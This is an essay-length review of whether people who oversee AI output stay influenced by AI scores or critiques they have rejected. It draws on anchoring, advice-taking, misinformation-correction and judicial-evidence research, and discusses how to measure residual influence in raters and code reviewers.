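# Do People Who Oversee AI Stay Swayed by Suggestions They Have Rejected?

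## What would it mean for a rejected suggestion to keep its influence?

People who check the output of AI systems often see an AI's opinion of it as they work. For example, a rater might be scoring a chatbot's answer out of 10 and see that an automated grader gave it a 9. The rater reads the answer, decides that 9is plainly too high, and enters 6. If the rater would have entered 5 without seeing the grader's score, then the 9 raised the rater's score by one point even though the rater rejected it.

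A rejected suggestion's *residual influence* is the difference between a person's judgment after rejecting it and the judgment they would have made had they never seen it. A *suggestion* here means any answer, score, label, critique or draft text that an AI shows someone before their final judgment. An *overseer* is anyone who judges an AI system's output or conduct, such as a rater, reviewer or auditor. Some overseers do red-teaming, the deliberate search for an AI system's failures and harmful behaviour. Others work in scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check alone. These methods often give the overseer an AI's critique or verdict as an aid, and they rely on the overseer to reject bad ones.

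Nobody can observe the 5. Once the rater has seen the 9, the unaided mark is only a supposition, and the rater may be a poor witness to it. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, asked 88 students to date 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Half of them guessed before seeing another student's guess. The other half saw that guess first, under instructions to enter the date they would have given without it. Their supposedly independent dates lay 22 years from the other student's guess on average, against 57 years for the dates of students who had truly not seen it. (Both figures are averages on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few enormous misses from swamping the rest.)

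Every student then gave a final date and was free to use the other guess. The change from "own" to final date shows deliberate use of the guess, while the gap between the two groups' "own" dates shows an influence that the exposed students had failed to remove. The exposed students also had more confidence in the guess, because their own dates had moved towards it and they took that closeness as confirmation. They put the chance that the true date fell in a set interval around the guess at 54.4 per cent, against 48.8 per cent in the other group, though the interval held the true date for only 15 of the 100 events.

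An estimate of residual influence needs a comparison with people who never saw the suggestion, or at least with judgments made without it. It also has to allow for influence in either direction, toward the suggestion or away from it. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found that people who saw a typical estimate before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, and ended up with fewer answers close to it than people who had judged first. An overseer annoyed by an inflated suggestion of 9 might well enter a 4, lower than the score they would have given without seeing it.

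### Five things that "rejection" can mean

The rater above looked at the 9 and decided it was wrong. In much of the relevant research, people set information aside for other reasons, and the reason changes what a sensible person should do next.

| Sense of rejection | What happens to the 9 | What the 9 still tells the rater about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source discredited | The rater learns that the grader emits random numbers | Nothing |
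| Content retracted | The developer withdraws the 9, which belonged to a different answer | Nothing, if the rater believes the retraction |
| Judged wrong | The rater reads the answer and concludes that 9 is too high | Often something, depending on why the grader erred |
| Ordered to be ignored | A supervisor instructs the rater to disregard the grader | As much as before the order |
| Merely not used | The rater enters a mark without forming any view of the 9 | As much as before |

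Psychologists who study retraction use the term *continued influence effect* for cases where people keep using information in their reasoning after someone has retracted it and they have understood the retraction. Jurors receive an order to ignore information when a judge tells them to disregard inadmissible evidence. A confession that the police obtained unlawfully may still be true, so a juror who lets it count is breaking a rule but not necessarily reasoning badly about the facts. Similarly, the students dating historical events were told to leave out the other guess but had no reason to think it worthless.

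Not using a suggestion is the easiest kind of rejection to record and the hardest to interpret. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments on numerical advice, which found that people were especially likely to keep their first estimate unchanged when the advice was close to it. The closer the advice was, the more it raised their confidence in the estimate they kept. A reviewing tool that records only "AI score not adopted" will therefore mix cases where the score was close enough to reinforce the reviewer's own judgment with cases where the reviewer dismissed it outright.

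The third sense, in which the person has judged the suggestion wrong, matters most for overseers. It is awkward to study because the experimenter has to measure both what participants thought of the advice and what they did with it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Eder et al., 2026) measured both, and found that participants who considered the AI's advice less correct moved more towards it. This could be influence surviving rejection, but it may also reflect distance, because the participants who moved more had first rankings farther from the AI's and so had more room to move. Schultze and colleagues also found that absolute movement grew with distance in ordinary advice-taking, where nobody had asked participants to reject anything.

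### The weight of advice

Most experiments on advice use a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final one. The standard measure of influence is the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

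Say an overseer first puts the chance that a system will fail some test at 40 per cent, sees an AI's estimate of 80 per cent, and settles on 46. The overseer has moved 6 of the 40 points between the two original estimates, so the weight given to the advice is 6/40, or 0.15. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice. Negative weights mean they moved away from the advice, and weights above 1 mean they moved past it.

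Typical values are well above 0.15. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 48 per cent of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested high quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral, and 32 per cent when it suggested low quality. The last figure is weak evidence that people cannot disregard bad advice, because even a novice's estimate can be informative and these participants were free to use it.

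The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are merely close, small revisions produce extreme values, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. With a first estimate of 40 and advice of 41, the same move to 46 gives a weight of 6. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn that clipping can hide the true size of the effect. They also describe an alternative that always stays between 0 and 1, which divides the size of the revision by that size plus the remaining distance to the advice. It stays in that range because it ignores direction, so an overseer who reacts to advice of 80 by dropping from 40 to 34 would score about 0.12, much like someone who had moved slightly towards the advice.

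A more practical problem is that the formula needs a recorded first estimate. The rater who saw the 9 on the screen never wrote down a 5. If the 5 were known, the weight would be (6 − 5)/(9 − 5), or 0.25, but in that workflow the weight can't be calculated from the rater's own entries. Asking for a first estimate would supply the missing number, but Koehler and Beauregard point out that the request may itself interfere with how people use the advice.

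People also change their answers when they get no advice. In Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, one group answered 16 factual questions twice, alone and with no new information in between. Their second answers differed from their first but were no more accurate on any question. The median error on the top speed of the world's fastest train went from 75 to 86 miles per hour, and on the height of the tallest building from 1,770 to 1,673 feet. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people unexpectedly had to give a second, different guess. The average of their two guesses was more accurate overall than a single guess, which suggests that people don't use everything they know in their first answer.

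This drift can bias the measurement. Someone whose first estimate happened to be unusually low will tend to give a higher one on a second try, and if the AI's suggestion is also higher, the rise looks like deference. A control group that judges twice without seeing any suggestion can correct for this. If people in that group who start at 40 drift to 43, then only 3 points of the overseer's 6-point rise can be attributed to the AI's figure, and the weight falls from 0.15 to 0.075.

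### When some weight is reasonable

Suppose the controls are in place and the weight is still 0.15. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what the suggestion was worth.

The simplest benchmark comes from combining two estimates whose errors are independent and do not lean in either direction. Each estimate's weight should be proportional to its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors. If both are equally precise, the right weight is one half, which is why Bailey and colleagues treat 50 per cent as the rational weight for well-intentioned, independent advice. If the overseer's estimates typically miss by 10 points and the AI's by 20, the precisions are 1/100 and 1/400, and the AI's figure should get a weight of 0.2. The overseer who began at 40 and saw 80 should then finish at 48. Stopping at 46 gives the AI's figure slightly too little weight.

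The calculation can also be reversed. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* converts a weight *w* into the ratio *w*/(1 − *w*), the precision the person seems to attribute to the AI relative to their own prior estimate. A weight of 0.15 gives a ratio of about 0.18. The overseer is acting as though the AI's typical error were about 2.4 times their own, which implies only modest trust in it.

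A suggestion that someone has judged wrong can pass this kind of test too. A rater who decides that a grader's 9 is too high may still learn something from it about the right mark. If the grader tends to score three points too high, its 9 is evidence for a mark near 6, and a rater who knew this and had 5 in mind would be right to go higher. But if the grader gave the 9 only because it treated an incomplete mathematical proof as complete, and the rater has spotted the missing step, the 9 gives the rater no further information. Two raters who are equally sure that the same suggestion is wrong can therefore be right to give it different weights.

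A number that people know to be random is the extreme case, because they should give it no weight. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration, participants watched a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated African countries' share of United Nations membership. Those who saw 10 answered 25 per cent on average, and those who saw 65 answered 45 per cent. This is *anchoring*, the pull of a judgment towards a value seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one.

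*Contamination* is the part of residual influence that the suggestion's evidential value does not justify. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (2002) repeats Wilson and Brekke's definition of a related psychological term, mental contamination, as unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that results in unwanted judgments, emotions or behaviour. Their definition depends on how the influence came about and whether the person wants it, while the one used here depends on whether the evidence warrants it. A rater could therefore be contaminated while fully aware of the influence, or could absorb a justified correction without noticing and not be contaminated.

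The distinction matters to a dispute about AI advice. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, takes issue with two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that an AI model was 85 per cent accurate and picked training examples to match, but the model did far worse in the real trials. In the second experiment, workers with the model's help were less accurate than unaided workers on the cases it got wrong, and Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers could have avoided the loss only by ignoring the model entirely on those trials, which would have been odd given its apparent accuracy. The experimenters had given them a strong prior. Collins also observes that whatever made workers less likely to follow the wrong recommendations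 made them less likely to follow the right ones.

This seems correct, within limits. Following advice that one has good reason to trust is not a bias, even when the advice turns out badly, so a study does not show contamination if it shows only that people moved towards an AI's wrong answer. Collins also argues that people more often give an AI too little weight than too much, since they often make a good model's output worse by adjusting it. That could be true on average even if people are still influenced by suggestions they have decided to give no weight. The argument also does not justify being influenced by the wheel, since Collins accepts that any trace of an irrelevant anchor in an answer means the person has adjusted too little.

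The clearest evidence of contamination therefore comes from experiments that use uninformative numbers, which least resemble a modern AI's output. Experiments with realistic AI advice are closer to an overseer's situation, but interpreting them requires an estimate of how informative the advice was, and few experiments include one.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion is a different failure

Much research on human oversight measures how often people adopt an AI's wrong answer, which the rater who entered 6 did not do. This uncritical acceptance is usually called *automation bias*. Rosbach and colleagues measured it by counting "negative consultations", in which a person replaces a correct first judgment with the AI's incorrect one.

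*Over-reliance* is broader. It means doing worse with AI help than without it on the cases where the AI is wrong. If the answer deserved a 5, the rater's 6 adds to over-reliance, but so does the 9 of a colleague who simply clicked "accept". An average over both doesn't show whether people are accepting wrong suggestions or rejecting them and still being swayed. The common wording doesn't separate these cases either. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) describes people as unable to ignore incorrect AI advice, which fits both the colleague and the rater.

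Formal treatments can miss residual influence altogether. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance as the probability that they choose the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here *a* is the final action, *y*^AI^ the AI's recommendation and *y*^H^ the person's own prediction. The framework compares the person's γ with that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both recommendations and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if their γ is higher than the ideal. This improves on the conventional rule, "accept the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong", because the ideal decision-maker is sometimes right to accept a recommendation that proves mistaken. It also distinguishes people who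 follow the AI too often from people who follow it at the right rate but in the wrong cases.

The rater's 6, however, equals neither the AI's 9 nor the unaided 5. The formula counts it as a refusal to follow the AI, just as it would count a 5. If a team of raters did this on every answer, their γ would be zero even though all their marks would be a point too high.

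## Can people disregard information they know to be useless or false?

Long before people began rating chatbots' answers, psychologists and legal scholars studied people in much the same position. They gave people advice labelled as worthless, retracted a fact they had supplied, or told people to ignore something true, and then tested whether the information still influenced people's decisions. It often did, but the effect is usually smaller than the most famous experiment suggests, and in some situations it is hard to detect at all.

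### Advice from a worthless source

The simplest test is to tell people that a piece of advice is useless and then show it to them. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) did this in four judge-advisor experiments, reported in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*. Participants systematically moved their estimates towards the advice, although it deserved no weight. Advice research usually finds the opposite, that people give advice less weight than it deserves.

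Some participants may have moved towards the advice deliberately, because they thought even poor advice deserved a little weight. Schultze and colleagues therefore controlled for how far participants had used the advice on purpose, and the shift remained. If someone means to give a worthless figure 5 per cent of the weight but moves 15 per cent of the way towards it, the extra 10 percentage points are unintended influence.

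They also found that this unintended pull did not depend on the quality of the advice. If that is right, a label such as "expert" or "useless" changes how much weight people choose to give the advice, but the unintended pull is added regardless of the label. The extra pull might improve people's answers when the advice is good, because people tend to underuse good advice, but it can only add error when the advice is useless.

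Small shifts toward advice may also come from politeness, which would look the same as a failure to disregard it. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) describes Harvey and Fischer's suggestion that people give advisors a token amount of weight because an advisor who feels snubbed may not help again. But politeness is an unlikely motive in the experiments reported in Schultze's doctoral dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010). The advice there supposedly consisted of random numbers from a computer, and participants still failed to discount it completely.

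Schultze traced part of this excess to participants misjudging how valid the numbers were. Some were not fully convinced that the numbers were worthless, perhaps because displaying a number can look like a hint from the experimenter. Better evidence about the source might correct that belief and reduce that part of the shift.

People discount worthless numbers to some extent. *Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) compared genuine advice with arbitrary anchors in four experiments. Participants gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still shifted their judgments systematically. A rater who learns that the automated grader emits random numbers should therefore be influenced less by its 9, but perhaps still somewhat.

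### A fact that someone takes back

A retracted fact may be harder to discard than a random number, because people may already have used it to make sense of something. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes and repeats the standard experiment, which Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. In the original, American psychology students read short messages about the investigation of a warehouse fire, which mentioned a possible short circuit in a closet's wiring. One group also read that someone had carelessly stored volatile, flammable materials in the closet. A later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty before the fire. A control group learned from the start that it was empty.

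The two groups remembered the story about equally well. But when they explained the fire in their own words, the students who had read about the flammable materials referred to them more. The gap was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

Correcting the information sooner did not help. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) tested 64 students, some of whom read the correction in the very next message and others six messages later. The students then answered questions such as why the fire had been so intense, or why an insurer might refuse the claim. Those who read the immediate correction drew as many conclusions from the paint and gas cylinders as those who read the late one, and both groups drew more than students who had never been told about them. Overseers may therefore not be safe from a bad suggestion just because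 they reject it straight away. Forgetting the correction does not explain the effect, which occurs even when people remember the correction well, according to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010).

Laurent and colleagues found a smaller effect when they ran the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the false report. People who had read the report and its correction gave that answer an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, against 15.8 in the control group. Someone who spread the points evenly would have given it 15. The difference between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original figure, and with so few participants the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

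Laurent and colleagues also discuss a 2019 study by Connor Desai and Reimers that is hard to interpret. Its control group never read the false report, but did read a message that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. The control group then referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that had read the report. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that merely mentioning the materials had been enough to influence the control group. Laurent and colleagues reply that the result fits just as well with a correction that worked completely, since people may think of flammable materials unprompted. Deciding between these explanations would require a third group that read nothing about paint. Similarly, studies of overseers can't treat a reviewer who was told to "ignore the AI's claim about the loop" as someone who never saw the claim.

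*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, correction did not entirely remove the effect of the misinformation, but the remaining effect was tiny, a correlation of −0.05 (p = 0.045), or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The warehouse fire therefore shows that the effect can happen, but is a poor guide to its usual size.

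Effects can differ widely between cases even when the average is this small. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when people had attributed the misinformation to a credible source, when they had encountered it several times, or when the correction came after a delay. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, or came from the source of the misinformation.

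### Did John kick the dog?

Most of the research on retraction concerns events. Overseers also form impressions of character, as when an auditor judges whether a system is generally honest, and there is weaker evidence that retracted information continues to influence these impressions. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, ran three online experiments with about 300 people in each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them neutral (he likes to sing in the car). One group read an accusation and, six statements later, its retraction. A second group read the accusation with no retraction, and a control group read something harmless instead of the accusation.

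Mickelberg and colleagues tried to make the accusation hard to disregard by having every participant also read a statement consistent with it, for example that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist. Participants then rated John's likeability from 1 to 7 and answered questions that measured, from 0 to 7, how much they relied on the accusation. The table gives the differences from the control group.

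| Accusation | Likeability, no retraction | Likeability, after retraction | Reliance, no retraction | Reliance, after retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 | +3.69 | +0.23 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 | +4.22 | +0.49 |
| Cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree | −0.69 | +0.08 | +3.74 | +0.02 |

After the retraction, a statistically detectable effect remained only in the experiment involving the dog. In the other two experiments, people who had read the accusation and then its retraction did not differ reliably from people who had never read the accusation.

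Those two retractions may not have worked perfectly. Mickelberg and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences were small enough to count as negligible, but could not establish that they were. Pooling the three experiments gave an effect on reliance of 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.52, and the result stayed inconclusive when they added their earlier experiments. They suggest that the true effect may be very small. With about 100 people in each group, a small effect would show up in some experiments and not in others, as happened here.

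The earlier studies they review are just as mixed. In one, people marked down a fictional politician over a donation from a convicted felon even after a correction, but only if the politician belonged to the party they opposed. In another, a mistaken psychiatric diagnosis kept affecting judgments of a patient. But in a third, a retraction fully undid the effect of reading that a student had slapped his girlfriend. Perhaps retracted information keeps its influence when it agrees with what people already believe, for example about the other party or mental illness. If so, an auditor who already suspects a model of deception might find it harder to disregard a withdrawn accusation, though these experiments tested only judgments of people.

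The dog example also shows why researchers can seem to disagree about whether corrections work. The retraction removed about 88 per cent of the accusation's effect on reliance. Someone who compared the corrected group with the uncorrected one would report that the correction worked very well, while someone who compared it with the control group would report the remaining 12 per cent or so as continued influence, and both would be right. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to Unring the Bell*, made the first kind of comparison across many studies and found that corrections have a moderate influence on belief.

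The distinction between the effect of a correction and the persistence of misinformation came up in a dispute over a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín, who concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were on average unsuccessful (0.11 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues rejected that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Chan and Albarracín answered in *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) that they had kept the two quantities separate and had never treated one as the reverse of the other. For overseers, persistence is the quantity that matters, because a rater who discards most of a bad suggestion can still be influenced by the rest.

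### Orders to ignore something true

Courts depend on people's ability to set information aside. Judges often have to look at evidence to rule on whether it is admissible. If they exclude it in a case they are trying without a jury, they must then decide the case as though they had not seen it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested this on sitting judges at five judicial education conferences. The average experience in each group ranged from about 7 to 14 years. Each judge read short written cases. Some received a version with inadmissible information, others the same case without it, and all ruled on the same question.

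In most of the cases, the judges themselves first decided whether to exclude the information. The right-hand column of the table covers judges who excluded it or had to disregard it under the rules.

| Inadmissible information | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it and had to disregard it |
|---|---|---|
| Injured plaintiff had offered to settle for $175,000 | Average award $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
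| Injured plaintiff had demanded $10 million | Average award $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Private tape on which the plaintiff undermines his own claim | 56% find for the plaintiff | 29% |
| Sexual history of the complainant in an assault case | 49% convict | 20% |
| Plaintiff's 14-year-old fraud conviction | Average award $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Crimes the defendant disclosed under a promise of protection | Average sentence 78 months | 85.9 months |
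| What the police found in a disputed search | 24% find the search justified | 28% |
| Confession taken after police refused the suspect a lawyer | 18% convict | 21% |

The first six rows all show a shift in the direction of the forbidden information, though the shift for the old fraud conviction is only marginally significant. A few very large awards inflate the averages, which therefore overstate the effect of the settlement demands on a typical judge. The median awards still shifted by a lot of money, even though the judges had just read that the demands were inadmissible. The median fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1,000,000 after the high one.

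The judges may have been unable to ignore the information, or they may have chosen not to. A judge who hears a plaintiff admit on tape that he never asked for the film credit he is suing over might quietly decide that he should not win. The admission is good evidence, so its effect is residual influence but not clearly contamination. Wistrich and colleagues think inability explains the results better overall, and their best argument comes from the settlement demands. No obvious conception of justice would lead judges to award an amputee less after a modest demand and more after an extravagant one.

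The last two rows are surprising. The search turned up ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun that matched a murder committed that evening, but judges who knew this were barely more likely to call the search justified than judges who were deciding whether to permit it. The confession included details the police had not told the suspect, but judges who excluded it convicted at almost the same rate as judges who had never heard of it.

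The samples were large enough to give a good chance of detecting a 30-point difference, like the one in the sexual-history case, but at most a one-in-four chance of detecting a 10-point difference. So the judges were clearly not swayed as badly as in some of the other cases, but they could have been swayed a little. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the confession may have affected how judges read the evidence, but that they made up for this by demanding more certainty before convicting. If so, the judges corrected for the confession instead of ignoring it.

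Researchers have studied jurors more than judges. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and an instruction to disregard it did not fully remove the effect, whichever side that was. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes their description of the remaining effect as "small" but "quite robust". When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it.

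Some individual experiments found otherwise. In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, 288 mock jurors watched a realistic videotaped trial for robbery and murder. Inadmissible evidence that pointed to guilt did not significantly change how often they convicted, but inadmissible evidence that pointed to innocence made them less likely to convict. It made no difference whether the judge's instructions stressed the defendant's rights or an accurate verdict.

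This resembles the judges' results, where a confession had no detectable effect but evidence that helped a defendant did. Perhaps people find it easier to obey a rule when doing so protects the accused. That can't fully explain the results, though, because the judges also gave a longer sentence to a defendant whose protected disclosures made him look worse, and *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2024) reports that the general finding is a bias towards guilty verdicts.

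### When disregarding works, and what carries over to overseers

In experiments by Johnson and Seifert, readers kept using discredited information when it explained what caused the events in a story, but not when the story mentioned the same content only in passing. Retracted information seems to keep influencing people when it explains something and they have no other explanation. The settlement demands may have had a similar advantage, because neither side in that case had proposed a figure at trial and the judges still had to arrive at one.

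If this holds for AI output, some forms of suggestion should be harder to disregard than others. If a critique claims that a program crashes because it mishandles empty lists, a reviewer who rejects the critique may have no other explanation for the crash. A stray remark about variable names should be easier to disregard. A score alone explains nothing, but it gives a reviewer who has to produce a score a number to start from.

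Other conditions are more speculative. Wistrich and colleagues point out that a higher court might well have reviewed and overturned the two rulings in which judges succeeded in disregarding the information, whereas the rulings in which they failed were mostly safe from appeal. They also suggest that judges may decide disputed searches by rules of thumb (for example, that an officer's vague report of a drug smell is not enough), so the outcome of the search has little influence on them. If these ideas are right, overseers should find it easier to disregard a rejected suggestion when they work from a detailed rubric and expect someone to check their marks. Neither idea has been properly tested, and Wistrich and colleagues say that testing the first would need more data.

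Of the people studied in this research, the judges are the most like professional overseers, and their results give little reason to think that training and experience are enough for people to disregard such information. In the cases where Wistrich and colleagues analysed length of service, longer-serving judges were not reliably less influenced. A few judges did seem to know their limits in the case of the private tape, and wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw. But Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges can generally tell which information they are able to ignore, so an overseer's confidence that a suggestion had no effect is weak evidence that it had none.

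However, these were short hypothetical cases with nothing at stake. A judge in a real trial has far more evidence to consider, which could weaken the effect of a forbidden fact, and a stronger motive to follow the rules. On the other hand, Walter and Murphy found that real-world misinformation was harder to correct than misinformation that researchers had made up. The effects may well run in the same direction for professional overseers, but I would not expect them to be the same size, and nothing here justifies subtracting a fixed amount from a rater's marks.

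These experiments also differ from AI oversight in how people learn that information is bad. In most of them, someone else told people that the information was useless, false or off limits. Many of the judges ruled on the information themselves, but they were deciding whether the law allowed it, not whether it was true. Overseers usually have to find out for themselves that a suggestion is wrong, by reading the answer. That could protect them, because they know why they rejected the suggestion and don't have to trust someone else's retraction. It could also leave them more open to influence, because a wrong suggestion may still be partly right, and they have to work out which part to keep.

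Whether people can disregard such information probably depends largely on whether they can check the facts for themselves. Readers of the warehouse story could not look in the closet, and the judges could not determine from the trial evidence what an arm is worth. A reviewer who can run the program can rely on the result, which is better than relying on the memory of a rejected critique. Scalable oversight is for tasks where people cannot easily make such checks, so its overseers are closer to the readers of the warehouse story.

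## Why might a rejected suggestion go on working?

Programmers who review code have an advantage over the readers of the warehouse story, because they can check the code themselves. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. An AI tool reports a 90 per cent chance that the fault is in a function called `retry_payment`, which sends a payment again when the bank's server doesn't answer. According to the tool, the function never checks whether the first payment went through. The reviewer opens the function, finds the check, and rejects the claim.

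The reviewer still has to rate how likely each function is to contain a serious fault, and to find the one that is charging people twice. Without the tool, the reviewer would have rated `retry_payment` at 15 per cent. The real fault, which is elsewhere, lets customers press the "Pay" button twice before the page reloads. The dismissed claim could still affect this work in at least five ways. Several could operate at once, but they call for different safeguards.

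### Starting from the AI's number

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start from the number they have seen, move away from it, and stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich later described this as a loop: a person tests whether the current value seems plausible, shifts it if it doesn't, and repeats this until a value passes. Someone coming down from a high number will therefore stop at the top of the plausible range. If the reviewer finds anything from 5 to 30 per cent plausible for `retry_payment`, they will come down from 90 and stop at 30, twice their unaided rating. Rejecting the 90 is only the first step in this process, so it doesn't keep the reviewer from stopping too soon.

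Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote the idea as a formula. If each step has size *s*, each pause lasts *p* seconds, and the person takes *n* steps in all, then the distance moved after *t* seconds is

$$\text{adjustment}(t) = \begin{cases} \lfloor t/p \rfloor \cdot s & \text{if } t < n \cdot p \\ n \cdot s & \text{if } t \geq n \cdot p \end{cases}$$

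Suppose a reviewer rejects a suggestion of 90 and adjusts down from it to 30 in three steps of 20 points, each taking 2 seconds. The reviewer would reach 30 after 6 seconds, but would only have come down to 70 if forced to answer after 3. People in a hurry should therefore finish closer to the rejected suggestion.

Across four preregistered studies with 898 participants, time limits had almost no effect on the strength of anchoring (a correlation of 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.09). In the largest study, 368 people saw an example answer, supposedly from another participant, before estimating quantities such as the top speed of a house cat. Those under time pressure took about 4 seconds per answer and the others about 10, but the example answers did not have a detectably stronger effect on the hurried group's estimates.

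Some of these tests were weaker than others. In a study of river lengths, participants with a time limit did not report feeling more hurried than those without one. In two other studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options, anchoring largely disappeared, so there was little for time pressure to strengthen. Röseler and colleagues reject the version in which people move steadily away from the anchor, but think people may adjust back and forth. If they are right, giving the reviewer longer to settle on a rating probably won't help much. Writing down 15 before seeing the 90 might help, because the reviewer would then start from a different number.

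### Evidence that comes to mind

In Strack and Mussweiler's *selective accessibility* model, anchoring comes from the evidence people recall. To decide whether a value is too high or too low, people first consider whether it could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Those facts are then easier to recall when people form their own estimate. While checking the AI's claim, the reviewer remembers that `retry_payment` changed last month, that its author was new to the team, and that the bank's server often fails to respond. These facts are still true after the reviewer finds the check, and they make a rating of 30 per cent seem sensible to the reviewer, who never thinks of the function's thorough tests.

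Participants in ordinary anchoring experiments already reject a value in a sense, because they usually have to say it is too high or too low before giving their own estimate. Even an absurd value can sway them. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes an earlier experiment in which considering an age of 140 raised people's estimates of Mahatma Gandhi's age.

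Their own first experiment resembled professional review. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 experienced mechanics and dealers and asked each what it was worth, mentioning that he had thought of 2,800 German marks or, to others, 5,000. Each expert said whether this figure was too high or too low and then gave an estimate. Before estimating, half of them also had to give reasons against the experimenter's figure.

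Experts who gave no counter-arguments valued the car at an average of 3,563 marks after hearing the high figure and 2,520 after the low one. For those who gave counter-arguments, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap two-thirds smaller. All the experts had the car in front of them, which suggests that access to the facts is not enough to prevent anchoring when the answer is a matter of judgment. Mussweiler and colleagues accept that anchoring is unlikely when people know the exact answer. The reviewer's risk rating should therefore be more vulnerable to anchoring than their answer to a question that a test run can settle.

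The car experiment is better evidence that counter-arguments help than of why they help. In a second experiment, 31 students estimated political probabilities, such as Chancellor Kohl's chance of winning the next election, after comparing them with a supposedly random figure of 20 or 80 per cent. Arguments in favour raised the estimates and arguments against lowered them, whichever figure the students had seen. The gap between estimates made after the high and low figures did not reliably change, though the groups were too small to rule out a change. Counter-arguments may simply push people in the other direction, which would fit almost any theory of anchoring. Röseler and colleagues also regard selective accessibility as falsified, citing work by Harris and colleagues and by Bahník.

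If the model is right after all, one good reason for dismissing the AI's claim may not be enough to end the claim's influence on the reviewer. Finding the check answers the AI's argument, but it doesn't bring to mind other evidence that the function is sound. Judging the function first would help because the reviewer would recall evidence before the AI's claim could influence what came to mind.

### A gap in the story

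People who read about an event form a mental representation of it, called a *situation model*, which includes what caused the event and what might follow. According to the *model-updating account* of the continued influence effect, people add information to this model and then fail to revise the model fully when someone retracts the information. Removing a cause from the model leaves its effect unexplained. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes how people with an incomplete model go back to the misinformation to make sense of events.

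The reviewer explained the double charges in three steps: the bank's server fails to answer, `retry_payment` sends the payment again, and the customer pays twice. Finding the check rules out the second step, but the reviewer has nothing to replace it with. The reviewer therefore writes "possibly a timing problem around retries" in the notes and goes on treating retries as central to the problem.

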